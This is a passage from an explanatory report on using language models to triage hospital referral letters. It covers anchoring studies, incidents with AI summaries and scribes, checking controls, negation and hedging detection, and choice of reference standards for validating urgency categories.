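Errors in how a model weighs facts are harder to find, because a reviewer who checks the extracted facts against the letter sees nothing wrong. The most direct evidence comes from emergency departments. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, and two sizes each of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5) to assign emergency patients to one of five urgency levels.

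The researchers first gave the models complete written records. Weighted kappa against the correct urgency level ranged from 0.59 for GPT-5.5 to 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.6. They then used 425 simulated conversations between a nurse and a patient, and asked the models for an urgency level at five points in each. After the first four turns, which contain the chief complaint (the patient's main reason for coming), kappa ranged from 0.32 to 0.47. After the whole conversation it ranged from 0.33 to 0.46, so the vital signs and everything the patient said later made almost no difference to the models' agreement with the correct level.

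The researchers removed parts of the conversations to find out what the models were relying on. Deleting the opening changed the scores at every later point, but deleting later turns made almost no difference. When they moved the opening to the end, the final scores returned to their usual level, which suggests the content of the complaint mattered more than its position. If the same is true of letters, moving the stool test result to the top of the page might not be enough to make a model act on it.

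Claude and GPT-5.5 could find the warning signs in the later turns. In the most urgent simulated cases, both models picked out the same 3.8 signs on average. The probability that the Gemma and Qwen models gave to the correct urgency level was typically two to six times lower by the end of the conversation than after the opening. Srirag and colleagues conclude that models extract the evidence but fail to integrate it. This is plausible, but the two measurements come from different models, so they don't show that any one model both extracts the evidence and fails to integrate it.

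Every model rated some of the most urgent patients as less urgent than they were, and the models' answers clustered in the second and third urgency levels. Three emergency clinicians judged 50 of the same conversations, deciding for themselves when they had heard enough, and scored between 0.89 and 0.94. The best model under those conditions, the larger Gemma, scored 0.30. Turning on the models' reasoning modes mostly did not help.

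A referral letter arrives complete, like the written records on which the models did better, but its opening can suggest the answer. The invented letter, for example, begins by asking for a routine appointment for looser stools. To test for this, a hospital can delete the stool test result and run the letter again. If the system answers "routine" both times, the result had no effect on the category.

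Other studies suggest that the size of the problem depends heavily on the model. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports reasoning errors in 89 of 1,008 evaluations across 17 models. Anchoring was the most frequent cognitive bias, and invented information was rare. Three models, including Claude Opus 4.5, each made errors in 1.7% of evaluations, while Qwen3 Next 80B made them in 26.7%.

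Consumer products can fail in a similar direction. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported a test in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The product advised patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, which can be fatal, to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health.

### Incidents with letters and records

In 2025 a healthy man in his twenties in London received an invitation to diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported that the man's GP record contained a summary by Annie, a tool from Anima Health. He had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, which the summary omitted. It instead described chest pain, probable angina, type 2 diabetes and a list of medicines with doses. It gave the sender as "Health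 Hospital" in "Health City".

Dr Matthew Noble, an NHS representative speaking for the practice, called the incident a "one-off case of human error". He said a member of staff had noticed the mistakes and begun to correct them, but was distracted and saved the original version. He added that the software only suggests codes and a summary, and that a person has to review every document. Anima Health did not respond to Nolan's questions. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips were "fairly inevitable" if software produces completely inaccurate summaries.

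Both explanations can be true. A person made the last mistake, but there would have been no wrong summary to save if the software had summarised the right illness. The address looks like placeholder text, so the model may have received little or none of the real letter. If that guess is right, a rule that stops the system when a document is nearly empty would have prevented the summary.

Practices still use such tools. Chiddingfold Surgery's *Clinical Letter Processing With AI* (2026) tells patients that software suggests codes from hospital letters and that trained staff check every one.

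A false entry can also keep a patient from getting care. Digital Health's *Thousands of patient records reviewed after GP coding errors* describes faulty vaccination records linked to the software company Accurx. Some people may have missed an invitation as a result, though the health secretary said there was no evidence of harm.

Older document software has lost whole letters. A fault in Docman, which about 6,000 English practices used, stopped letters that arrived by NHS email from reaching patients' records, according to ITPro's *GPs unable to fully access digital patient records after faulty update*. Pulse reported that some practices had to check more than a thousand documents by hand. Checking a model's output would not reveal a letter that the model never received, so the hospital has to compare the number of letters that arrive with the number that reach a queue, and investigate any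 difference.

Errors can also enter a letter before the GP sends it, because some GPs use AI scribes to write up consultations. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) lists cases collected by the patient watchdog Healthwatch England. One scribe replaced a drug with another of a similar name, and another invented a doctor's advice to continue taking Prozac. Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that Ontario's auditor general found incorrect, incomplete and invented information in tests of scribes that the province recommended. If a letter contains such an error, a triage system could read it correctly and still put the patient in the wrong queue.

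None of these incidents gives an error rate. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) draws on 44 stories from people who chose to send them in, and says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians writing their own notes. The stories do show that patients sometimes notice errors that professionals miss, but this is little help in triage, where patients usually don't see what the system extracted.

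### Quotation checks

The simplest control is to apply the quotation check suggested earlier for the GP's request to every fact. Ordinary software rejects any fact whose supporting quotation is not in the letter. If the model adds "has lost 6 kg" to the example letter, it has nothing to quote, and if it invents a quotation, the software won't find it in the letter. The check takes little computing and gives the same answer every time. It would probably have rejected most of the false diabetes summary, provided the software had the real letter to search.

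Checking that each quotation appears in the letter cannot catch an omission, because the check covers only what the model wrote. A summary that leaves out the stool test still passes if its quotations are accurate. Misattribution can pass as well. If the letter says "His sister had bowel cancer", the model can quote "had bowel cancer" as part of the patient's own history. Requiring whole sentences would at least show the reviewer that the letter was describing his sister. The check also passes an old result presented as current, and a correct list of facts followed by the wrong urgency category.

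When the software searches the letter for a quotation, it should ignore differences in spacing, because a line break in the middle of a phrase can make an accurate quotation fail to match. For numbers, it should also match the name of the test and the unit, or a "46" from elsewhere in the letter could support the wrong claim.

### A second model as checker

A second model can check whether the letter supports each statement in the output, which finds fabrications and some misattributions. Many checkers do only this, but the only way to find omissions using just the two texts is to check whether the output covers each sentence of the letter.

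The second direction is harder because the checker has to decide which missing facts matter. Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences of a patient's record clinicians had used in their own summaries. For each new AI summary, their system takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences, uses a language model to check which ones the summary leaves out, and shows those to reviewers. Doctors who reviewed the top ten candidates for each summary confirmed 5.6 omissions on average, compared with 3.3 for a system that used a language model to judge importance. Lin's system took less than 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 US cents per summary.

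A letter is short enough for the checker to examine every sentence, so a hospital might not need the ranking step. Learning importance from past behaviour could also carry past mistakes into triage. If earlier staff often overlooked results below a signature, a model trained on their notes would learn to treat those results as unimportant.

Clinicians do not fully agree on what counts as an omission. In *CARE* (2026), which describes another checker, two clinicians' labels for omissions in hospital summaries had an agreement score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. Automated labels agreed with the clinicians' at 0.80. For notes of conversations, agreement fell to 0.72 between the clinicians and 0.66 between the automated labels and the clinicians'. A checker of this quality is useful, but it would still miss some omissions that a clinician would mark.

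Checkers also flag correct statements as errors. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that strict comparison with the source counts legitimate clinical inference as hallucination. In a summary of the invented letter, "stool test above the referral threshold" would be correct and the most useful line. A strict checker might delete it because the letter never mentions a threshold.

A second model is least reliable at catching errors in how the first weighed the evidence. In the emergency study, the six models' answers agreed with each other more than with the correct answers, so using one of these models to check another would often repeat the mistake. Srirag and colleagues warn that a vote among models could make anchoring worse.

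### Abstention

Abstention means the system gives no category and sends the letter to a person. The confidence flag in the bowel referral study is one version. Fixed rules can also trigger abstention, for example when the recognition software can't read part of a page, when a letter contains two stool test results with different dates, or when the GP states a lower urgency than the model infers.

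Abstention is much better at catching omissions when the system has to fill in a compulsory list of fields. If it must enter either a stool test result or "not found" for every bowel referral, somebody can see when the result is missing. "Not found" does not show whether the GP left out the result or the system missed it, so a person has to check the original letter and any attachments.

Abstention can't catch an error that triggers no rule and comes with high confidence. Staff also have to read every letter on which the system abstains, so a 40% abstention rate leaves them with 40% of the reading. The table lists what each control can be expected to catch.

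| Error | Quotation check | Second model | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fabrication** | Most | Many | Some, if confidence is low |
| **Omission** | None | Some, if it starts from the letter | Blanks in compulsory fields |
| **Misattribution** | Few | Some | Few |
| **Time** | Few | Some | Letters with conflicting results |
| **Weighing** | None | Unreliable | Cases where a fixed rule disagrees |
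| **Misread scan** | None | Only if it receives the page image | Pages that the software reports as unclear |

These entries are judgements based on how the controls work, and a supplier should replace them with measurements. Asgari and colleagues did something similar when they had GPT-4 revise a note that contained fabrications and omissions. For letters, a supplier could take 200 correct outputs, insert one known error into each and count how many errors of each kind each control catches. It should also run the controls on the unaltered outputs to count false alarms, because staff who see too many may stop reading the real alarms.

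## Negation and hedging

A system can find every symptom and disease named in a referral letter and still misread the letter, because GPs also mention symptoms that patients don't have, diseases that they only suspect and illnesses in the patient's family. "No rectal bleeding" contains the words "rectal bleeding", and a program that misses the "no" could record the opposite of what the GP meant. The third premise of the safety case therefore also requires the system to correctly identify the assertion status of each finding, meaning whether it is present, absent, possible, conditional, historical or someone else's.

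| Assertion status | Example | What the system records if it loses the status |
|---|---|---|
| **Present** | "Looser stools than usual" | Looser stools (correct) |
| **Absent** | "No rectal bleeding" | Rectal bleeding |
| **Possible** | "I cannot exclude bowel cancer" | Bowel cancer |
| **Conditional** | "Please see him sooner if the bleeding recurs" | Bleeding now |
| **Historical** | "Bowel polyp removed in 2015" | A bowel polyp now |
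| **Someone else's** | "His sister had bowel cancer" | Bowel cancer in the patient |

Negation marks a finding as absent, and hedging marks it as uncertain. One finding can have two statuses at once. In "His father may have had bowel cancer", the cancer is both uncertain and not the patient's, so a system that allows only one label per finding has to drop one of these statuses.

### Scope

The scope of a negating word is the text it applies to. In "No rectal bleeding but looser stools", "no" applies to the bleeding but not to the stools. People usually work this out without noticing, but some common constructions are difficult for software, and a few are difficult for people too.

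- *Lists.* "No rectal bleeding, weight loss, abdominal pain" probably denies all three symptoms. In "No rectal bleeding, weight loss 6 kg", the patient has lost weight, and only the figure makes this clear.
- *Double negatives.* "Cancer has not been excluded" leaves cancer possible, although "not" and "excluded" each usually signal absence.
- *"No change in".* "No change in bowel habit" denies a symptom, but "no change in the bleeding" means that the patient is still bleeding.
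- *"Denies".* "Denies rectal bleeding" records the patient's own account. If the GP adds that the patient's wife has seen blood in the toilet, the denial is no longer good evidence of absence.
- *Question marks.* "?cancer" means that the GP is considering cancer. "Weight loss?" could be a question that the GP copied from a form and never answered.

### NegEx, step by step

*A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001) describes NegEx, the best-known program for finding negations, which uses a list of 35 phrases and a rule about distance. In the sentence "He denies rectal bleeding or weight loss, but reports diarrhoea," the first two findings are negated and the third is not.

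1. NegEx takes one sentence at a time and removes the punctuation.
2. It marks the clinical terms that it finds in a medical dictionary, and from then on each term counts as one word: He denies [rectal bleeding] or [weight loss] but reports [diarrhoea].
3. It sets aside phrases that only look like negations, such as "gram negative" and "not rule out". This sentence has none.
4. It searches for a true negation phrase and finds "denies".
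5. It marks a clinical term as absent if no more than five words separate it from that phrase. A few phrases, such as "unlikely", also work backwards on terms that come before them.

NegEx correctly marks the rectal bleeding and weight loss as absent, because the rectal bleeding directly follows "denies" and only two words separate "denies" from the weight loss. But it also wrongly marks the diarrhoea, the patient's main complaint, as absent, because exactly five words separate it from "denies".

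The first step causes another problem for referral letters. Once NegEx has removed the punctuation, "?cancer" is simply "cancer".

Chapman and colleagues tested NegEx on 1,235 findings in 1,000 sentences from hospital discharge summaries. It correctly marked as absent 77.8% of the findings that doctors had judged absent, and left 94.5% of the others unmarked. These percentages imply that it wrongly marked about 49 findings as absent, which is the more dangerous error in triage because it can delete a symptom. A simpler program, which negated everything from the negation phrase to the end of the sentence, identified more of the absent findings (88.3%) but left only 85.3% of the others unmarked. Extending the scope of a negation phrase covers more of a long list of denied findings, but it also takes in findings that the doctor never denied.

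Some mistakes were unrelated to distance. NegEx treated "versus" as a negation and was wrong all 16 times, because a doctor who writes "pneumonia versus bronchitis" is unsure which it is. It also made mistakes with "not", which rules out an infection in "This is not an infection" but not in "This is not the source of the infection". Chapman and colleagues acknowledged that returning only "absent" or "not absent" was a limitation. According to the NegEx project page, later versions can also return "possible".

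### Time and person

*ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extended the method. A negation lasts until the end of the sentence unless a word such as "but" stops it, so the diarrhoea in the example is not negated. The program also records when a condition occurred and who had it. It assumes that every condition is affirmed, recent and the patient's own unless it finds a trigger. "Father" changes the person, "history" changes the time, and "if" makes the condition hypothetical. Some triggers follow the condition, as in "viral infection is ruled out", an example from *ContextD*, a Dutch version of the program.

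On 90 emergency department reports, ConText found 97% of the negated conditions, and 97% of the conditions it marked as negated were negated. It did less well on historical conditions, finding 67% of them, and on conditions that belonged to someone other than the patient, finding only four of eight. Even people found a few sentences hard to classify, such as "no vomiting without having the cough".

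For referral letters, the definition of "historical" matters more than the error rate. ConText was meant to detect acute chest illness, so it counted anything that had begun at least 14 days earlier as historical. If a GP wrote "3 months of diarrhoea", the program would classify the reason for the referral as past history. A supplier that reuses an old component in a letter system needs to check definitions like this one as well as the published scores.

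### The 2010 i2b2/VA task

In the 2010 i2b2/VA challenge, a research competition, 21 teams had to assign one of six statuses to each medical problem in a set of hospital notes. *Improving Classification of Medical Assertions in Clinical Notes* (Kim, Riloff and Meystre, 2011) reports each status's share of the 18,550 test examples and the winning system's F1 scores. F1 combines recall (the share of true cases that the system found) with precision (the share of its labels that were correct). It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a high score requires both to be high.

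| Category | Meaning | Share of test examples | Winner's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Present** | The patient has the problem | 70.2% | 95.9 |
| **Absent** | The patient does not have it | 19.5% | 94.2 |
| **Possible** | The patient may have it | 4.8% | 64.3 |
| **Hypothetical** | It might occur in future | 3.9% | 88.4 |
| **Conditional** | It occurs only in some circumstances, such as on climbing stairs | 0.9% | 26.3 |
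| **Not the patient's** | Someone else has it | 0.8% | 82.4 |

The winner's overall score was 93.6, which mostly reflects the two most common categories. A system that got every "possible" problem wrong would lose less than five percentage points of overall accuracy. After the competition, Kim and colleagues raised their own system's overall score to 94.2, above the winner's, but it still recognised only 54% of the "possible" problems and gave about 400 suspected problems some other label.

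The competition had no category for history. Its "hypothetical" category covered what the first table above calls conditional, such as bleeding that might recur. A supplier that quotes a score for "conditional" should therefore say which definition it used.

### Tests of language models

*Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025) used 12,444 examples from the same competition's test data to compare GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that the researchers had trained on this task. They also tested commercial services from Amazon and Microsoft, which both scored lower overall than GPT-4o. The researchers work for a company that sells clinical text software, so they had an interest in the result.

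In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) built a benchmark from hospital notes, radiology reports and pathology reports. In one test, they gave 500 short extracts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it to rate how certain the writer was about a named finding, on a five-level scale. The next table compares these results with the 2010 winner's.

| System | Source of scores | "Absent" | "Possible" |
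|---|---|---|---|
| **2010 winner** | Kim and colleagues | 94.2 | 64.3 |
| **GPT-4o** | Kocaman and colleagues | 89.1 | 69.2 |
| **Trained Llama 3.1 8B** | Kocaman and colleagues | 97.5 | 75.9 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | Du and colleagues | 94.6 | 67.0 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the test examples differ and Du and colleagues separate "possible" from "probable". Still, every system scored about 20 to 30 points lower on "possible" than on "absent". The models are old by late 2026 standards, and the best current ones may do better, which is a reason to test the model the hospital would use.

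For a language model, recognising a hedge when asked about it is easier than preserving it during another task. In the main experiment, Du and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b rewrite 1,200 documents, either as a handover summary for clinicians or in plain language for patients. The documents contained 9,184 findings worded as absent or uncertain. Software checked whether each finding was still in the new text and, if so, whether its level of certainty had changed.

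With a basic prompt, the models kept between 33% and 55% of the findings. Of these, they preserved the level of certainty in 34% to 46% and turned 38% to 45% into definite statements. They added doubt to only about 2% or fewer, so almost all the errors were toward greater certainty. An instruction to preserve uncertain statements helped, especially in summaries, but the best result was only 62.5%.

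These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. The labels came from a rule-based program that was right 82% of the time in a manual check, and similar software might miss a hedge that a model had rephrased. About a third of the findings were plain denials, so the results are not about hedges alone. Even so, summarising a letter and then triaging the summary adds an unnecessary risk, so the step that picks the category should receive the original text.

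Du and colleagues suggest that the models can recognise uncertainty but don't prioritise preserving it. That explanation fits denials better than hedges, since Gemini often failed to recognise "possible" even when asked directly.

Storing the status of each fact can help, but only if later steps use it. Stinard (2026), in *ClinicalBench*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 questions about the hospital records of 43 patients. Stinard's system gave every fact an assertion label recording its status and chose which facts to retrieve according to the type of question. In a blinded comparison of 50 questions, two outside doctors judged its answers correct 22 percentage points more often than those of a model with no access to the records. The gain over an ordinary search of the same notes was about 9 points, by automatic scoring. The labels did not improve overall accuracy until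 the search also used them.

### Why doubt is harder than denial

Saying that a symptom is absent usually removes a reason for urgency. An exception is "no pulse in the left foot", where a sign of health is missing. But a reader who understands the negation can normally predict its effect on urgency.

A hedge weakens a statement but often makes a referral more urgent, because the possibility of a serious disease is a reason to investigate quickly. "Probably irritable bowel" is more worrying than "irritable bowel" because it leaves room for another diagnosis. "Possible cancer" is less certain than "cancer" but far more urgent than no mention of cancer. The effect of a hedge therefore depends on which diagnosis the GP doubts and how dangerous the alternative would be.

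Only about 6% of urgent suspected cancer referrals end in a cancer diagnosis, so a program that rounded each patient's chance of cancer to yes or no would output "no" for a typical patient on the pathway. It would be right about 94% of the time, but it would remove the suspicion of cancer that was the reason for the referral.

Some GPs may write phrases like "I cannot exclude something sinister" so often that the phrase carries little information. In the invented letter, the stool test result of 46 is enough to decide the urgency, but if the result were missing, the phrase would be the only sign of the GP's worry. A hospital can check how informative such phrases are by comparing how often cancer was found after past letters with and without them. Until it has done so, it has no good reason to let a system ignore them.

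### Fields that allow only yes or no

Many systems turn a letter into a form before they judge urgency. Suppose that the form has a field for bowel cancer.

| What the GP wrote | Yes/no field | Field with assertion status |
|---|---|---|
| "Biopsy confirmed bowel cancer" | Yes | Present |
| "I cannot exclude bowel cancer" | Yes or no, both wrong | Possible |
| "Colonoscopy last month found no cancer" | No | Absent |
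| "His sister had bowel cancer" | No | Someone else's |
| Nothing about cancer | No | Not mentioned |

If the model answers "no" for the hedged letter, four different patients end up with the same entry and can't be distinguished at any later step. If it answers "yes", a patient with a vague worry gets the same entry as one with a confirmed cancer. In either case, the model may have interpreted the letter perfectly and still given a wrong answer, because the form allows only "yes" or "no".

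The loss would affect a fair number of findings. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) found that 2,066 of the 14,049 findings (about 15%) in the chest X-ray reports it studied were tentative. It also notes that when a doctor doesn't mention a finding, it is often unclear whether the finding was absent or the doctor left it out for brevity. "Not mentioned" therefore needs its own value. Some standard databases make it difficult to distinguish absent findings from unmentioned ones. Stinard notes that OMOP, a widely used format for health data, leaves negated conditions out of its table of patients' conditions.

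A better field would record both the status and the GP's exact words. The wording matters because "possible" can mean anything from a strong suspicion to a formality, and a consultant who checks the entry may interpret the phrase differently from the model.

### How clinicians read "likely" and "possible"

Clinicians also disagree about what such phrases mean. da Silva, Mendes and colleagues (2022), in *Communication in radiology*, asked 56 radiologists and 50 referring doctors at a cancer centre in São Paulo to rank ten terms from 1 (most against a diagnosis) to 10 (most in favour). Agreement was poor, with kappa between 0.10 and 0.35.

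| Term | Radiologists: average (range) | Referring doctors: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| **Suspicious** | 8.2 (6–10) | 7.4 (5–9) |
| **Probably** | 7.8 (3–10) | 8.0 (6–9) |
| **Possible** | 6.9 (2–9) | 7.8 (5–9) |
| **Indeterminate** | 4.5 (1–10) | 4.9 (1–9) |
| **Unlikely** | 2.7 (1–8) | 2.9 (1–9) |

The two groups' averages are close, but individual doctors disagreed widely. One radiologist ranked "possible" as low as 2 and another as high as 9. On average, the radiologists treated "suspicious" as clearly stronger than "possible", but the referring doctors put "possible" slightly higher, a difference that matters for cancer referrals.

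Everyday words cause the same trouble. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* notes that "likely" could mean a chance of at least 50% to one person and at least 75% to another. It adds that context, including how common people think the event is, can change how they interpret these words.

Doctors do better when they only have to compare two phrases. Rabaey and colleagues had four language models rank 42 hedging phrases by comparing them in pairs, each in a real sentence. Six doctors then judged which phrase in each of 50 pairs expressed more certainty. They matched the models' ranking 78% of the time on average, and agreement among the doctors was good (kappa 0.72). The two GPs matched the ranking 66% and 82% of the time. Doctors therefore share a rough order that models can learn, but converting "possible" into "30%" adds a precision that the GP never intended.

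One remedy is for the hospital and its GPs to agree on a few terms with fixed meanings. In the São Paulo study, 86% of the referring doctors and 68% of the radiologists supported a standard vocabulary. An agreed vocabulary would not help with letters from GPs who ignored it, so the hospital would still have to test the system on ordinary hedges.

### Testing with pairs of letters

The most direct test uses pairs of letters that differ in a single negation or hedge. Clinicians decide in advance whether the difference should alter the urgency, and the hospital checks whether the system's category changes as they expected. The pairs below are based on the invented letter. Except in the last row, both letters omit the stool test result, because that result alone would decide the category. A hospital's own clinicians would have to confirm the expected changes.

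| First letter | Second letter | Expected change |
|---|---|---|
| "No mass felt" | "Mass felt" | More urgent |
| "I do not suspect cancer" | "I cannot exclude cancer" | More urgent |
| "Irritable bowel" | "?cancer" | More urgent |
| "Refer again if the bleeding recurs" | "The bleeding has recurred" | More urgent |
| "Weight steady" | "No weight loss" | None |
| "No rectal bleeding", result of 46 | "Rectal bleeding", result of 46 | None |

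The fifth pair is based on an idea from *NAST* (2026), which tests medical image models with descriptions that mean the same thing, one with a negation and one without, such as "no pneumonia" and "aerated lungs". If the category changes between two such letters, the system is reacting to the word "no" instead of the patient's condition.

The test needs separate scores for missed flips and wrong flips. A missed flip is a pair where the category should have changed and didn't. A wrong flip is a pair where it changed and shouldn't have, or moved in the wrong direction. A system that called every letter urgent would make no wrong flips but would miss every flip it should have made, while one that reacted to every change of wording would make wrong flips but miss none. A combined score could be the same for both systems. *CXR-ContraBench* (2026) also counts reversals separately. In 84,966 of 135,754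 cases where an X-ray finding was present, the model MedGemma chose an answer that denied it. MedGemma was reading images, so this rate is weak evidence about letters.

Suppose a hospital tests a system on 2,000 letters, made up of 1,800 ordinary letters and 100 pairs. The system gets 1,746 (97%) of the ordinary letters right. Its results on the pairs follow.

| Type of pair | Pairs | Correct | Missed flips | Wrong flips |
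|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Negation, category should change** | 30 | 27 | 3 (10%) | 0 |
| **Hedge, category should change** | 30 | 9 | 21 (70%) | 0 |
| **Category should stay the same** | 40 | 36 | 0 | 4 (10%) |

If each failed pair contains one wrongly classified letter, the system classified 172 of the 200 paired letters correctly and 28 incorrectly. Its overall accuracy is then 1,918 out of 2,000, or 95.9%. A supplier could truthfully advertise that figure even though the system's answer stayed the same for 70% of the hedges that should have changed it.

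Testing without the pairs would barely reveal the failure. If the urgency of 20 letters in an ordinary sample of 2,000 depended on a hedge, and the system got 14 of those wrong, its accuracy would fall by only 0.7 percentage points. The direction of the errors also matters. If the system rated both letters routine in 18 of the 21 hedge pairs it missed, most of the failures would be under-triage, and the safety case should report them as under-triage.

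When Stinard audited a sample of the benchmark's automatically generated reference answers, 56% were defective, and a later check found eight that attributed a relative's disease to the patient. Clinicians should therefore independently write the expected change for each pair before anyone runs the system. If they disagree about a hedge, the pair should go in a separate group, for which the right output may be to send the letter to a person. The hospital should also run each letter several times, or it may mistake random variation for a response to the wording. It will need more pairs to rule out a smaller failure rate.

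*Negation's Not Solved* notes that privacy rules limit how many collections of clinical text researchers can share. Hospitals can, however, exchange invented letters freely and add new pairs whenever one of them finds a phrase that its system misreads.

A hospital that discovered the 70% failure could also add a rule outside the model that sends a letter to a clinician whenever a hedge appears near the name of a serious disease. A short list of hedges, including the question mark, would catch many of these letters. Before relying on the rule, the hospital should count how many past letters the rule would have selected, because GPs may hedge so often that the system would save clinicians little reading.

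## Correct urgency and tests on past letters

Even a system that reads letters correctly can misjudge urgency, so the fourth premise of the safety case is that it assigns the right categories to past letters. Researchers call testing this retrospective validation, because the test uses letters that a hospital has already collected and usually triaged. The test can't delay anybody's care, so it normally comes before any test on live letters. But somebody has to decide what counts as the right category, and that decision can determine whether the system passes.

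A hospital could choose among four reference standards.

| Reference standard | What it measures | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| **Category originally assigned** | Agreement with whoever triaged the letter at the time | Treats that person's mistakes as correct |
| **Expert panel's consensus** | Agreement with specialists who read the same letter | Ignores facts that the letter omits, and can hide disagreement |
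| **Diagnosis later made** | Whether the system picked out the patients who had the disease | Treats a justified suspicion as an error if the patient is well |
| **Harm from waiting** | Whether delay made the patient worse | Makes urgent patients look safe if the clinic saw them quickly |

Suppose the hospital classed the man in the invented letter as routine, and a colonoscopy months later found no cancer. A system now reads his old letter and proposes the suspected cancer pathway. That is the right answer under NICE's guideline because his stool test result was 46, and a panel of specialists would probably agree. But it would count as over-triage by three of the four standards, because it differs from the original category, he did not have cancer, and the wait did him no harm.

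### The category originally assigned

The original category is the easiest standard to obtain because it is already in the hospital's records. But if the original triage missed 20 of 100 urgent letters, a perfect system would appear to over-triage those 20, while a system that made the same 20 mistakes would score 100%.

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026) applied this standard to 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The two best of the seven language models, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose the same category as the emergency doctors 61.7% of the time, with a weighted kappa of about 0.47. However large the sample, this comparison cannot show whether the models or the doctors were right about the other 38.3%.

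Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, compared three sets of emergency cases whose labels differ in quality. With the same simple prompt, the model's weighted kappa was 0.92 on teaching cases from a triage handbook, 0.60 on Korean hospital records that three experts had re-labelled, and 0.56 on American records labelled with the triage nurse's original category. Asking the model to reason step by step barely changed its scores on the first two sets but lowered its score on the American records to 0.39. Lee and colleagues suspect that faulty labels partly caused this drop. That is plausible, though the American records also gave the model the least information to reason about.

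Older research on outpatient letters had similar problems. Lim Fung and colleagues reviewed ten studies published by February 2024. Three of them tested software that predicted urgency, and all three compared its predictions with clinicians' labels.

| Clinic | Labelled letters | Urgent letters found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ear, nose and throat, Australia** | 1,689 | 62% of the most urgent | 51% of its most urgent labels were wrong |
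| **Spinal surgery, UK** | 413 | 49% | 25% of non-urgent letters |
| **Eye clinic, Australia** | 208, of which 52 for the final test | 69% | 4% of non-urgent letters |

None of these results would support a safety case. The reviewers also rated the risk of bias as high for the spinal and eye studies and unclear for the third. Of all ten studies, they rated four as high risk, four as unclear and two as low. They report high accuracy in seven studies, but most of the ten predicted something other than urgency, such as the disease or the right specialty. *The use of artificial intelligence models for interpretation and triage* (Foley, Hession and colleagues, 2026) is a plan for a wider review that will include language models.

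### The diagnosis later made

A diagnosis has the advantage of not depending on anyone's opinion of the letter. Maarseveen, Glas and colleagues (2025), in *Improving musculoskeletal care with AI enhanced triage through data driven screening*, used diagnoses in a study of 8,044 Dutch referral letters to 12 rheumatology clinics. They trained conventional machine-learning software to predict rheumatoid arthritis and other outcomes from the words in each letter.

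The researchers measured the software by its AUC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease above one without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. For rheumatoid arthritis, the AUC was 0.78 on held-out letters from the two largest clinics and 0.74 at the other ten. In the 5% of letters that the software ranked highest, 46% of patients had the disease, compared with 13% in the first 5% of actual appointments, so the software's ranking improved the order of the queue. But at the cut-off the researchers chose, the software found only 71% of the patients with rheumatoid arthritis, so a clinic could not safely send everyone below the cut-off to the back of the queue.

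The diagnoses were also imperfect. Patients counted as having rheumatoid arthritis only if they started a suitable drug and stayed under the clinic's care for at least three months, so someone who moved away after a month counted as not having it. About 5% of diagnosed patients later received a second diagnosis code. The letters also covered only people who had attended a clinic, which left out those who gave up waiting.

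A more basic problem is that a diagnosis is not an urgency category. Maarseveen and colleagues had too few cases of rare diseases to train software for them. Giant cell arteritis, which can cause blindness, needs an appointment much sooner than most rheumatoid arthritis does. Software that ranked a letter about giant cell arteritis low would still be correct on this test, because the patient doesn't have rheumatoid arthritis.

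A benign diagnosis also doesn't show that the triage was wrong. Scoring urgent suspected cancer referrals by final diagnosis would count the roughly 94% that don't lead to a cancer diagnosis as mistakes, including many that followed the guideline exactly. It is more informative when a patient whom the system called routine turns out to have cancer. Somebody should then re-read the letter to see whether it contained a warning. Some letters won't have contained one, and in those cases the system's answer was reasonable.

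### Harm from waiting

Triage is meant to prevent harm, so harm seems the most natural standard for correct urgency. It is also the hardest to use, because nobody can observe the same patient after both a short wait and a long one. If a clinic sees every patient with suspected giant cell arteritis the next day and none goes blind, it will record no harm in that group. A system trained on those records could then classify such patients as safe to wait.

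Serious harm is also rare. In the earlier worked example, delay harmed 1.5 patients per 100,000 letters, far too few to compare two systems. The hospital would do better to investigate each case of harm and use a different standard for the overall score.

### An expert panel's consensus

The panel is probably the best main standard for past letters. Its members see the same letter as the system and judge what was reasonable on the day. They should each read it independently, without seeing the original category, the system's answer or what happened to the patient, and then discuss any disagreements. But the panel can be unanimous and still wrong if the GP left out the decisive fact. Checking for later cancer diagnoses among the "routine" patients would reveal some of those cases.

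Roberts tested 23 language models against a panel's judgments in July 2026. One rheumatologist wrote the 20 test referrals, which ranged from emergencies to conditions that could wait a year. The panel was the four rheumatologists whose agreement the first section described (kappa 0.60). They triaged the referrals independently and then settled on a consensus. For 8 of the 20 referrals, they agreed that either of two adjacent categories would be correct.

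Each model triaged every referral three times with a simple prompt and three times with an advanced one, which gave 2,760 answers in all. A case counted as correct if at least two of the three answers matched the consensus. The best models were right on 18 of the 20 cases.

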